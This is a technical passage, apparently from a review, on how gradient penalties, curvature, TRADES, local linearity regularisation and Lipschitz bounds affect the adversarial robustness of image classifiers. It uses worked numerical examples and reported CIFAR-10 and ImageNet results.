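To limit changes around x, one has to know both the gradient at x and how fast it can change nearby. Let f be a smooth function, such as the loss or a score, and let G be the norm of its gradient at x. Suppose that within a distance ε of x, the slope along any straight line changes by at most K per unit of distance. This curvature bound K is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. At a distance t from x, the slope along a line from x is at most G + Kt. Integrating from 0 to ε gives the bound from Taylor's theorem:

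change in f ≤ ε · G + ½ · K · ε².

The penalty acts directly only on G, the gradient norm at a training point. With a gradient norm of 0.1, a curvature bound of 100 and a radius of 0.5, the gradient term is 0.05 and the curvature term is 12.5, so reducing the gradient to zero lowers the bound only from 12.55 to 12.5. The terms are equal at a radius of 0.002, and beyond that the curvature term is larger. The function 0.1t + 50t², which has a slope of 0.1 at t = 0 and a curvature of 100, reaches the bound by rising exactly 12.55 between t = 0 and t = 0.5.

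The effect on a certificate is just as small. If the margin between two classes is 1, with the same gradient norm and curvature bound, the prediction is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.1404. If the gradient were zero, this distance would be 0.1414.

Hoffman and colleagues justify their penalty with a Taylor expansion but drop the higher-order terms, which they call negligible for small enough perturbations. In this example, those terms are negligible only for perturbations much smaller than 0.002. Finlay and Oberman keep the error of the linear approximation in their bound. They conclude that robustness follows if the margin is large and the gradient and the approximation error are both small.

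Finlay and Oberman's argument for squaring the gradient depends on curvature too. They consider an attacker who maximises the loss minus a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2s) for a perturbation δ. If s is below 1/K, the result is at most

ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖², with λ = s/(1 − sK).

Minimising the penalised loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the objective of this form of adversarial training. But if K is 100, s has to be below 0.01, and a perturbation of length 0.5 then subtracts more than 12.5 from the attacker's objective. The bound therefore allows such a perturbation to raise the loss by more than 12.5.

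Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty responds to some curvature because it measures the change over a nonzero distance. For the function 0.1t + 50t² at t = 0, a step of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the squared penalty is 36 times larger. They regard this error as useful, since lowering the penalty also lowers the curvature along the step. However, the penalty covers only a short step in one direction, unlike penalties computed by searching a whole ball.

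*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the curvature term by using the largest gradient norm in the ball. The loss can rise by at most ε times that norm. In the example, the largest slope is 50.1, about 500 times the slope at the training point.

### The next linear piece of a ReLU network

The Taylor bound does not apply across the kinks of a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps between one linear region and the next. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows when the gradient at x is enough to find the decision boundary. It compares the distance from x to the edge of its region with the distance to the point where the region's linear function would change the prediction. If the second distance is shorter, it is the exact distance to the decision boundary.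 Otherwise, the prediction cannot change before the edge, but the gradient at x does not determine the slope beyond it.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gradient at 0 is zero no matter how steep the ramp is. The finite-difference penalty is also zero there, because a zero gradient gives no direction for the step.

Croce and colleagues found that the linear regions of ordinarily trained networks were too small for useful guarantees, so they added a penalty that pushes both the edges of the regions and the decision boundary away from the training points. Penalising second derivatives at the training points would not help, because these derivatives are zero inside every linear region. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) therefore uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because its training method relies partly on a curvature term.

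Kinks also make the penalty harder to minimise. Etmann describes how the penalty can jump when the weights change slightly. If a change in a bias moves the ramp, which has a slope of 50, over the training point, the squared gradient there jumps from 0 to 2,500. Just before the jump, the penalty's derivative with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty does nothing to prevent it. Etmann argues that averaging over many training points makes such jumps less of a problem in practice.

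Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used ImageNet to test the effect of the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced ReLU with GELU in one copy, and briefly retrained both versions. They then trained each either with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient or with adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm limit of 4/255.

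| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3 | 32.6 |

With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network misclassified 83% of the unaltered images. Its low accuracy under attack therefore mainly shows that training failed, not that the network had small gradients at the data and steep regions nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in the gradient. They also found that training with the penalty required an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, even in smooth networks.

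Gradient penalties can work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman used finite differences to train a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 that classified 91.0% of the unaltered images correctly and 41.3% under maximum-norm attacks of 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 83.7% and 54.0%.

A smooth activation does not guarantee low curvature. The function GELU(100x)/100 differs from ReLU(x) by less than 0.002 everywhere, but its curvature at 0 is about 80. The Taylor bound applies to it, but the curvature term can be much larger than the gradient term.

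### Confident predictions

The loss gradient can be small simply because the network is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is then

p − y,

where p contains the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, this difference approaches zero, and the loss gradient Jᵀ(p − y) can become very small even if the scores are steep. *GAUGE* (2026), which uses gradients to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, differentiates the score instead of the loss to avoid this problem.

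Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10.2 that falls by 146 per unit of distance, as in the earlier ResNet-56 example. The network gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.000037, so its loss gradient has a norm of only 0.000037 · 146, or about 0.005. Yet a perturbation of length 0.07 can change the prediction. At the decision boundary, both classes have a probability of one half, and the loss gradient has a norm of 73. The Jacobian penalty is large even at the original point, because a margin with a slope of 146 requires the Jacobian to have a Frobenius norm of at least 103.

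The two penalties also respond differently to the scale of the scores. In this example, doubling all the scores doubles the Jacobian but reduces the norm of the loss gradient from 0.005 to about 0.0000004. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor lowers the Jacobian penalty. Neither change makes the network more robust, because every prediction stays the same.

On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty lowered the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. The norm alone does not show how much of this reduction came from smaller scores.

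Ross and Doshi-Velez found that loss gradients vanished in networks trained with defensive distillation. This method trains a network on another network's output probabilities and divides the scores by a large number, here 50, during training but not afterwards. The resulting network is extremely confident. On MNIST, an attack that followed the loss gradient usually left the image unchanged, because the gradient was too small for the computer to represent. But the gradients for incorrect labels were very large, and adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled one.

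Networks trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty instead gave the other classes higher probabilities, and their gradients for correct and incorrect labels were similar in size. Penalising the loss gradient therefore allows saturation but does not necessarily cause it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest penalising the gradient of the scores as an alternative. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compares Jacobian penalties on scores and on probabilities, using 2,000 MNIST training images. It reports somewhat higher ordinary accuracy with the penalty on scores, but the experiment did not measure robustness.

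Newer methods still use penalties that can saturate. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains models that control robots from images and instructions, and penalizes the squared gradient of an action's log-probability. If a softmax produces the probability, this gradient vanishes as that probability approaches 1. The method also caps the penalty at a fixed value to keep training stable. Above the cap, the penalty stops changing with the weights, so it no longer reduces the slope at the steepest points.

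### Comparison with a global constraint

A pointwise penalty does not require special layers, so it works with the architectures that classify best. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied theirs to Swin-B, an image transformer. The resulting model classified 77.8% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.2% after ordinary training and 57.0% for the largest LipNeXt. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained Swin-B. Unlike LipNeXt's certified accuracy, these accuracies under attack are not guaranteed.

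The penalty needed five passes through the network per batch (measured at 1.8 seconds), compared with two for ordinary training (0.7 seconds) and eight for adversarial training (2.9 seconds). The penalty adds computation only during training, since the finished network makes predictions in the usual way.

The penalty also does not constrain the function between the training points. Suppose the training inputs 0 and 1 should have scores of −0.5 and 0.5. A straight line between them has a slope of 1 at both points, so a penalty on the score's gradient is positive. A function that is flat near both points and rises steeply between them has a penalty of zero. If the rise is near 0.5, both predictions are safe over almost half the distance between the points, as they are with the straight line. If the rise is near 0.01, a tiny change to the input can alter the prediction at 0, but the penalty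 is still zero. A global Lipschitz limit of 1 rules out both steep functions and allows only the straight line between the points.

Penalizing the gradient only at training points leaves the network free to change quickly elsewhere. This helps when the classes are far apart, because the network can change between them without becoming sensitive to small changes in the input near the data. The penalty also gives more weight to regions with many training points, since they contribute more terms. However, a test image may lie between training points, and Yang and colleagues found that gradient penalties did not produce very small local Lipschitz constants.

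A certificate needs either an upper bound on the slope throughout a ball around x, or upper bounds on the gradient at x and on the approximation error throughout the ball. The penalty provides neither, because it measures the slope only at the training points. Finlay and Oberman estimated the approximation error by sampling perturbations and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors they found. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with their penalty, this estimate implied an error rate of at most 19.4% under attacks of size 2/255, but actual attacks raised the error rate to 24.9%.

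## Methods that control sensitivity across a neighbourhood

A pointwise penalty measures steepness only at the training points, while a global constraint limits it everywhere. Other methods control how much a network's output changes over a region around each training point, usually the ball that an attacker could reach. Computing the largest change in a ball exactly takes too long during training, so some methods search for an input where the change is large, and others calculate an upper bound on the change. A search gives only a lower bound on the largest change, because it may miss the worst input. The calculated upper bound may be far above the largest change, but it can support a robustness certificate.

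### Searching for the largest change in the output

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which trains a network to minimise

loss at x + (1/λ) · the largest D(x, x′) over all x′ within ε of x.

Here D measures how much the predicted probabilities at x and x′ differ, and a smaller λ gives the penalty more weight. The original version uses a cross-entropy loss between the two outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities are the same. The TRADES penalty compares the output at x′ with the output at x, rather than with the correct label as adversarial training does, so it can also use unlabelled images.

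The argument for TRADES is clearest with two classes, when the sign of a single score f decides the prediction. A classifier can fail at an input x by misclassifying it, or by classifying it correctly but having a decision boundary within ε of it. The second failure is called boundary error. The penalty is the largest value of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) over all x′ within ε of x, where φ is a loss such as φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a). If there is a boundary within ε of x, the score at some x′ is zero or has the opposite sign, so the product is at most 0 and φ is at least 1. The average penalty is therefore at least the boundary error, and lowering the penalty limits that error.

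This holds only if the search finds the true maximum. TRADES uses projected gradient descent and starts from x plus a little random noise, because D has its minimum at x and so its gradient there is zero. The noise does not help if the network is flat around x. In the one-dimensional example with a ramp between 0.1 and 0.12, the search starts very close to 0, where the slope is zero, so it never moves and misses the change in prediction at 0.11. A random starting point within 0.2 of the data point would lie beyond 0.1 a quarter of the time.

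On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten search steps and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.031. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 in a ResNet-18 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.4% under an attack with 1,000 steps. They also tried Ross and Doshi-Velez's pointwise gradient penalty, which gave 0% accuracy under attack. But that network had the same clean accuracy as an undefended one, 95.3%, so the penalty may have been too weak.

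### Keeping the loss close to linear

A small gradient at x limits the change in loss nearby only if the loss is close to linear. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise departures from linearity directly. For a perturbation δ, the gradient predicts that the loss ℓ will change by δ·∇ℓ(x). The error of this prediction is

g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

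Let γ be the largest error in the ball and δ* the perturbation that produces it. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, minimises

ℓ(x) + λ · γ + μ · |δ*·∇ℓ(x)|.

For the earlier function 0.1t + 50t², with t up to 0.5, γ is 12.5, the curvature term that a pointwise penalty does not measure.

LLR can also detect a steep drop in the margin when a confident prediction makes the loss gradient small. The earlier ResNet-56 example had a margin of 10.2 and a loss gradient of only 0.005. A linear estimate from this gradient gives a rise in loss of less than 0.001 at a distance of 0.14. But if the margin keeps falling by 146 per unit of distance, it reaches about −10.2 at that distance, and the loss is about 10.2.

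For any perturbation, the change in loss is at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. However, the LLR penalty includes the gradient term only for δ*. Another perturbation may have a much larger predicted change, so the penalty doesn't by itself bound the loss over the ball. Qin and colleagues partly close this gap for the cross-entropy loss. They show that every predicted change is at most

√(2(γ + e)/p),

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If γ is 0.02, p is 0.8 and e is negligible, the predicted change is at most 0.22. A small γ is therefore enough when e is also small, but training does not control e separately.

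LLR also needs a search, but it can use fewer steps than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with one or two search steps and found that accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. The networks had learned loss surfaces so jagged that a short search could not find the adversarial examples nearby, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. The linearity error γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 after training with four or more steps. Adversarial training with four steps raised accuracy under attack to 45.9%, and 16 steps raised it only to 46.1%. An LLR network trained with two steps, using only the γ term, reached 44.5%.

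The full comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the attack. All three networks below have the same architecture, and the attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn. Entries are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Attack on each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
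| LLR | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training did best against the weaker attack and worst against the stronger one. The stronger attack reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' published TRADES network to 52.6%, about four points below the figure they reported. Of the two methods that had exceeded 54% under the weaker attack, LLR lost less accuracy, which fits the idea that a nearly linear loss is easier for an attack to search.

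On ImageNet, LLR with two search steps reached 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. Adversarial training with 30 steps reached 69.2% and 39.7%, and took 36 hours compared with 7 for LLR on the same hardware. Under attacks of size 16/255, neither method exceeded 7%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reduces the search to a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs and penalises the linearity error there. This is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

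### Searching for the steepest pair of inputs

TRADES and LLR penalise the size of a change, regardless of how far the search had to move to produce it. Other methods penalise the Lipschitz ratio itself. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, uses the penalty

max(0, |f(x + r) − f(x)| / ‖r‖ − K),

where K is the largest permitted ratio and r is chosen to make the ratio as large as possible. Slopes below K cost nothing.

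Earlier attempts with randomly chosen pairs had worked poorly on complex data. When there are many inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, the ratio in a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the maximum. Terjék instead takes a tiny random step from x, computes the direction in which the output changes fastest from there, and moves x a random distance in that direction. For a linear function, one calculation finds the steepest direction exactly. For a neural network, the result is approximate, because the steepest direction close to x may not be the steepest further away.

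The penalty covers pairs in which one input is a data point and the distance between the inputs is random. Terjék applied it when training image generators, to the networks that score real and generated images, which the theory requires to be 1-Lipschitz. The experiments did not test whether the penalty makes classifiers robust.

Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, let both inputs move. (Their method, Cheap Lipschitz Training, has no connection with OpenAI's image model of the same name.) They keep a set of input pairs and add to the training loss

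λ · the largest ratio ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ in the set.

Before each weight update, gradient ascent moves both inputs of every pair to increase their ratio. The program raises λ while training accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it otherwise.

Moving both inputs can reveal a ramp even when the network is flat at both. Suppose a pair starts at 0 and 0.3 in the one-dimensional example. The outputs differ by 1, so the ratio is 3.3. Moving the inputs closer together increases the ratio until they reach the two ends of the ramp, where it is 50. But if both inputs start below 0.1, the ratio is 0 and neither moves. Bungert and colleagues start from images and noisy copies of them, so many pairs may begin on the same side of a boundary.

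The penalty targets the global Lipschitz constant, and the pairs are not restricted to a ball. In practice, it constrains the network only where the pairs fall, whereas the paper's proofs concern the exact constant. For example, if the network can fit the training data perfectly and the solutions converge as λ approaches zero, their limit is a perfect fit with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant.

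The experiments were small. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained with a 90% accuracy target, correctly classified 91.6% of clean test images and 36.2% under Euclidean attacks of size 2. Without a penalty, the figures were 89.8% and 25.3%, and an ordinary weight penalty with the same target gave 89.7% and 24.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which is harder, the highest accuracy under attack was 14.9%, up from 1.9% without a penalty, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 83.1%.

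### Bounding the local constant during training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, calculate an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant over all pairs in a ball. They start from the layerwise product bound and leave out neurons that cannot change anywhere in the ball. Consider the network

f(x) = 10 · ReLU(10x₁ − 5) + ReLU(x₂)

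at the input (0, 1), with a radius of 0.14.

1. Find the range of each neuron's input over the ball. The first ranges from −6.4 to −3.6 and the second from 0.86 to 1.14.
2. Identify the neurons whose output is constant. The first neuron always outputs 0, because its input is always negative.
3. Delete that neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
4. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Both are 1, so the local bound is 1. The global product bound is about 100.5.

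Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the global product bound. In deeper networks, the ranges for one layer determine the ranges for the next, and they widen from layer to layer because the calculation assumes that every input to a neuron can take its worst value at the same time.

Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a trainable maximum so that more neurons are constant. A neuron whose input stays above the cap has a constant output too. They do the same for MaxMin, the activation that sorts neurons in pairs, by putting an upper limit on the larger value and a lower limit on the smaller one. An additional penalty pushes the neurons' ranges into the constant regions. One version of the training uses Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin loss but replaces the global bound with the local bound at each image.

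The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. All the networks have six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP is an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz constant with ranges for individual neurons.

| Training | Activation | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| Local bound with GloRo loss | ReLU | 76.4 | 51.3 |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7 | 51.3 |
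| Local bound with BCP loss | ReLU | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Cayley layers | MaxMin | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| Local bound with BCP loss | MaxMin | 77.4 | 60.7 |

With the same loss and activation, the local bound adds 2 to 3 points of certified accuracy and about 5 points of clean accuracy. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raises certified accuracy more, by 9.1 points for GloRo and 6.4 points for the local method.

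The benefit comes mainly from training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Even in the ReLU network they trained with the local bound, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, compared with 54.3% for the local one.

Every image needs its own power iteration in every layer. Huang and colleagues save the resulting vectors for each training image, so that two rounds per update are enough. When they started from random vectors instead, two rounds underestimated the norms and gave a certified accuracy of 0.5%, while ten rounds gave 51.6%. After training, one layer needed 137 rounds on average to converge. However, only 13.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images needed the local bound, because the global bound had already certified the others or an attack had already succeeded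 on them.

Neurons that are active throughout the ball also don't tighten the method's bound. Both neurons in the earlier function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) are active near x = 1, so the local constant is 1, but the bound stays at 5.10 because neither neuron's output is constant. Semidefinite methods and exact solvers can use the fact that a neuron is always active, but Huang and colleagues consider them practical mainly for small networks that have already been trained.

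### Improving the global bound instead

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* tightens the bound without restricting it to a ball. Its method, LipLT, uses the identity

ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2.

For two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, the linear halves combine into the single matrix W₂W₁. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

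This bound is never larger than the product bound. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), W₂W₁ is 1, so the bound is 3.05, compared with 5.10 for the product bound and 3 for semidefinite programming. LipLT extends the same idea to deeper networks.

The method also trains with the direct bounds on score differences mentioned earlier, which LipLT computes. For a correctly classified image, it divides the correct class's lead over each other class by the bound for that pair, then takes a smooth minimum of the results. This gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a penalty in the training loss increases this bound. The bounds on score differences are directional in that each concerns one pair of classes, but they hold for all inputs. On the trained CIFAR-10 network, √2 times the product bound was 139.75. Using LipLT instead of the product bound reduced this to 23.43, and bounding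 the score differences directly reduced the average to 11.26.

Using ReLU and the same layer arrangement as Huang and colleagues' network, this global method certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255. This was 3.5 points more than the best local result, but clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, the global method certified only 18.0%, compared with 23.4% for the local one. On MNIST, the paper reports certifying 63.4% at a radius of 1.58, 7.5 points more than earlier work. But its table omits Leino and colleagues' earlier result of 62.8%, obtained with a global bound and MinMax activations, which reduces the lead to 0.6 points.

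### Whether local bounds are worth the cost

Local bounds can be tighter, but before Huang and colleagues' work, Leino and colleagues had argued that this advantage may disappear if training makes the global constant small. They proved that a suitable function exists, and also noted that a local bound, unlike a global one, must be recalculated for each image, with memory use growing with the number of images processed together.

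Leino and colleagues compare GloRo with BCP, which they count as a local method. On CIFAR-10, GloRo needed more passes through the training data, but training took about 92 minutes in total, compared with 158 for BCP. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo took about 9 hours compared with 23, and used 10 megabytes per image instead of 715. These figures don't cover Huang and colleagues' method, which was designed to be more efficient than other local bounds. Leino and colleagues also accept that a tight local bound could certify more images after training, and suggest slower methods as a fallback where the global bound fails.

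SLL, LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt, which have the leading CIFAR-10 results since 2023, all use global bounds. The smallest LipNeXt in the earlier comparison reaches 71.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated images, over 10 points more than the best local network here. But the globally bounded networks are also much larger and use newer architectures and losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

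Orthogonal layers, which BRONet and LipNeXt use, would also benefit little from deleting constant neurons. Suppose we keep p rows and q columns of an n × n orthogonal matrix. The full matrix preserves lengths, so it maps the inputs that use only the kept columns to a q-dimensional space of outputs. If p + q is greater than n, this space shares a direction with the p-dimensional space of kept outputs. An input mapped to that direction keeps its full length, so the smaller matrix still has norm 1. For example, deleting 45% of the rows and 45% of the columns would leave the layer's bound unchanged.

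## Whether penalties at training points control sensitivity elsewhere

A gradient penalty limits how steep a network is at its training points. But attackers move inputs away from those points, and the network has to classify images it never trained on. So its sensitivity also matters in the rest of the ball around each training point, in the balls around new inputs, and in regions far from any data.

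The penalty alone does not guarantee low sensitivity away from the training points. In practice, it makes networks much less sensitive around training images, though adversarial training usually reduces sensitivity more, and the benefit carries over to new images of the same kind. The penalty may have no effect far from the data, but robustness to small changes rarely depends on the network's behavior there.

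### A fragile classifier with zero penalty

Suppose the sign of a score F decides between two classes, and F classifies every training point correctly, so no training score is 0. Choose a smooth increasing function h with h(0) = 0 whose slope is zero at every training score. By the chain rule, the gradient of the new score h(F(x)) is

h′(F(x)) · ∇F(x).

The factor h′(F(x)) is 0 at every training point, so the gradient penalty is 0. But h(F(x)) always has the same sign as F(x), so the two classifiers make the same prediction for every input. Any adversarial example for F is therefore also an adversarial example for h(F).

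If the training scores are all −1 or 1, for example, one suitable function is

h(s) = (15s − 10s³ + 3s⁵)/8.

The slope of h is 15(1 − s²)²/8, which is 0 at −1 and 1 and positive everywhere else. The function also leaves the training scores unchanged, since h(1) = 1 and h(−1) = −1. Its second derivative is 0 at both scores, so a penalty on curvature at the training points would not detect the problem either. A similar polynomial exists for any finite set of training scores.

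Making the penalty stronger does not help. Multiplying h by a large constant brings the classification loss at every training point close to 0 and keeps the gradients there at exactly 0, so the training objective can get as close to its minimum as desired, at any penalty strength, without changing any prediction. With more than two classes, applying the same increasing function h to every score preserves the order of the scores, and the whole Jacobian is 0 at the training points if h has zero slope at every value the scores take there.

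A two-class ReLU network needs only two more neurons to achieve this. Let a be a positive number smaller than the absolute value of every training score. The new score

ReLU(F/a + 1) − ReLU(F/a − 1) − 1

equals −1 where F is below −a, 1 where F is above a, and F/a in between. It has the same sign as F everywhere and is constant around every training point. The ramp in the earlier one-dimensional example has this shape.

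### Whether training avoids such functions

The penalty allows the constructed function, but training may not find one like it. A defender of gradient penalties could argue that networks with smooth activations cannot easily change slope sharply next to every training point, and that gradient descent tends to find simpler functions. A network that is flat at 50,000 training images might then be fairly flat around them.

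*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this reply. It proves that stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate tends to reach solutions with lower curvature with respect to the input. The proof assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, and that the loss has second derivatives in both the weights and the inputs, which rules out ReLU. It also assumes that a ratio computed from the layers' outputs, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

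The theorem only compares two learning rates and gives no upper bound on the curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues also studied a different kind of robustness. They wanted the explanation of a prediction to stay the same under small input changes, whereas a robust classifier has to keep the prediction itself the same.

Smooth activations and ordinary training are not enough for robustness. Swin-B has smooth activations, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that a normally trained version had 0% accuracy on ImageNet when an attack could change each pixel value by a single brightness step.

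Training can also make predictions less stable. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES and tracked the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same under attack, whether or not it was correct. This share fell during training and was lower in wider networks. They point out that an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and that learning to tell the classes apart tends to destroy this stability.

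The reply could still be right about combining smooth activations with a gradient penalty. Testing this requires measuring sensitivity away from the training points where the penalty is applied.

### Sensitivity around training and test images

Yang and colleagues measured the largest ratios of score change to input change around test images for standard and adversarial training, and these ratios are also available for other methods. Each ratio is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores divided by the largest change in any input value, and the search for the maximum took ten gradient steps. The result can only underestimate the local Lipschitz constant, because one of the two inputs compared is always the test image and the search may miss the maximum.

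The table shows Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 0.031 in each input value. Accuracies are percentages, and the attack is ten-step projected gradient descent. The accuracy on attacked training images is the accuracy on attacked test images plus the gap they report between the two. The number after TRADES is the weight of its penalty.

| Training | Average ratio | Clean, test | Attacked, training | Attacked, test |
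|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74 | 25.26 | 21.32 |
| Local linearity (LLR) | 94.68 | 91.44 | 26.55 | 22.05 |
| Adversarial | 26.23 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, 1 | 28.01 | 84.96 | 88.26 | 43.66 |
| TRADES, 6 | 13.05 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

The gradient penalty made the ratio about 15 times smaller than standard training did, although it penalized the slope only at the training points. But the network classified only 25.3% of its training images correctly under attack, compared with 94.9% when they were unaltered. Its main weakness was therefore already present in the balls around the training points, before it was tested on new images.

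The limited robustness from the penalty carried over almost completely to new images. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 26.6% of the training images and 26.4% of the test images correctly under attack. With adversarial training, the shares were 93.6% and 52.1%. Searching the balls during training made the network very robust around the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

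The CIFAR-10 ratios do not clearly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that gradient penalties fail to produce very small local Lipschitz constants, because the ratio with the penalty is 28.53, close to the 26.23 with adversarial training. Their results on other datasets support the conclusion better. In the table below, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine, and the MNIST figures are for the smaller of two networks.

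| Average ratio | MNIST | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.25 | 149.82 | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient penalty | 26.05 | 40.83 | 886.75 |
| Local linearity (LLR) | 30.44 | 61.64 | 4,795.66 |
| Adversarial | 8.84 | 13.03 | 287.97 |
| TRADES, 6 | 2.87 | 5.20 | 200.90 |

On all three datasets, the ratio was about three times as high with the gradient penalty as with adversarial training. Without random crops and flips of the training images, the ratio was also higher on CIFAR-10, at 33.27 with the gradient penalty and 16.90 with adversarial training.

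The main CIFAR-10 results also show why the ratio alone is not enough to rank methods. TRADES with a weight of 1 had almost the same ratio as the gradient penalty but twice the accuracy under attack. LLR had more than three times the gradient penalty's ratio but about the same accuracy under attack. One likely reason is that the networks had different margins, which the ratio does not account for. The search may also have underestimated the ratio more for the gradient penalty, because a gradient-based search works poorly when it starts from a nearly flat point.

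The overall pattern on CIFAR-10 stayed the same under a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn. This attack lowered accuracy to 19.2% for the gradient penalty, 14.6% for LLR, 42.1% for adversarial training and 46.1% for TRADES with a weight of 6.

The penalty can even make a function slightly more sensitive. Yang and colleagues also tried an artificial regression task with 30,000 training examples. The mean squared error on unperturbed inputs was 0.010 with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised the error under attack from 0.027 to 0.050 and the average ratio from 0.341 to 0.377.

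### What smooth activations change

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results with a gradient penalty on networks with smooth activations. Their training objective is

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · (sum of the absolute values in ∇ℓ(x)),

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts changes in pixel values to the scale of the network's inputs. The part multiplied by 1.2 is the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for the strongest attack of size ε. The objective therefore resembles adversarial training with a linear estimate in place of a search.

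With a smooth activation, the gradient at a training point depends on nearby bends in the function. A ReLU neuron with a negative input has a slope of exactly 0, whether that input is −0.001 or −100, so the gradient doesn't show how close the neuron is to switching on. The slope of GELU is about −0.083 at an input of −1 and −0.012 at −3. A GELU neuron that is close to switching on therefore affects the gradient at the training point, and training can adjust the neuron's weights to reduce the penalty.

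This influence has a short range. At an input of −6, the slope of GELU is about −0.00000004. If a neuron's incoming weights have a Euclidean length of 10, changing the network's input by 0.3 can raise the neuron's input from −3 to 0. With a length of 1,000, a change of 0.003 is enough, so the bend affects the penalty only at training points very close to it. Smooth activations make functions like h(F) harder to represent with moderate weights, but do not rule them out.

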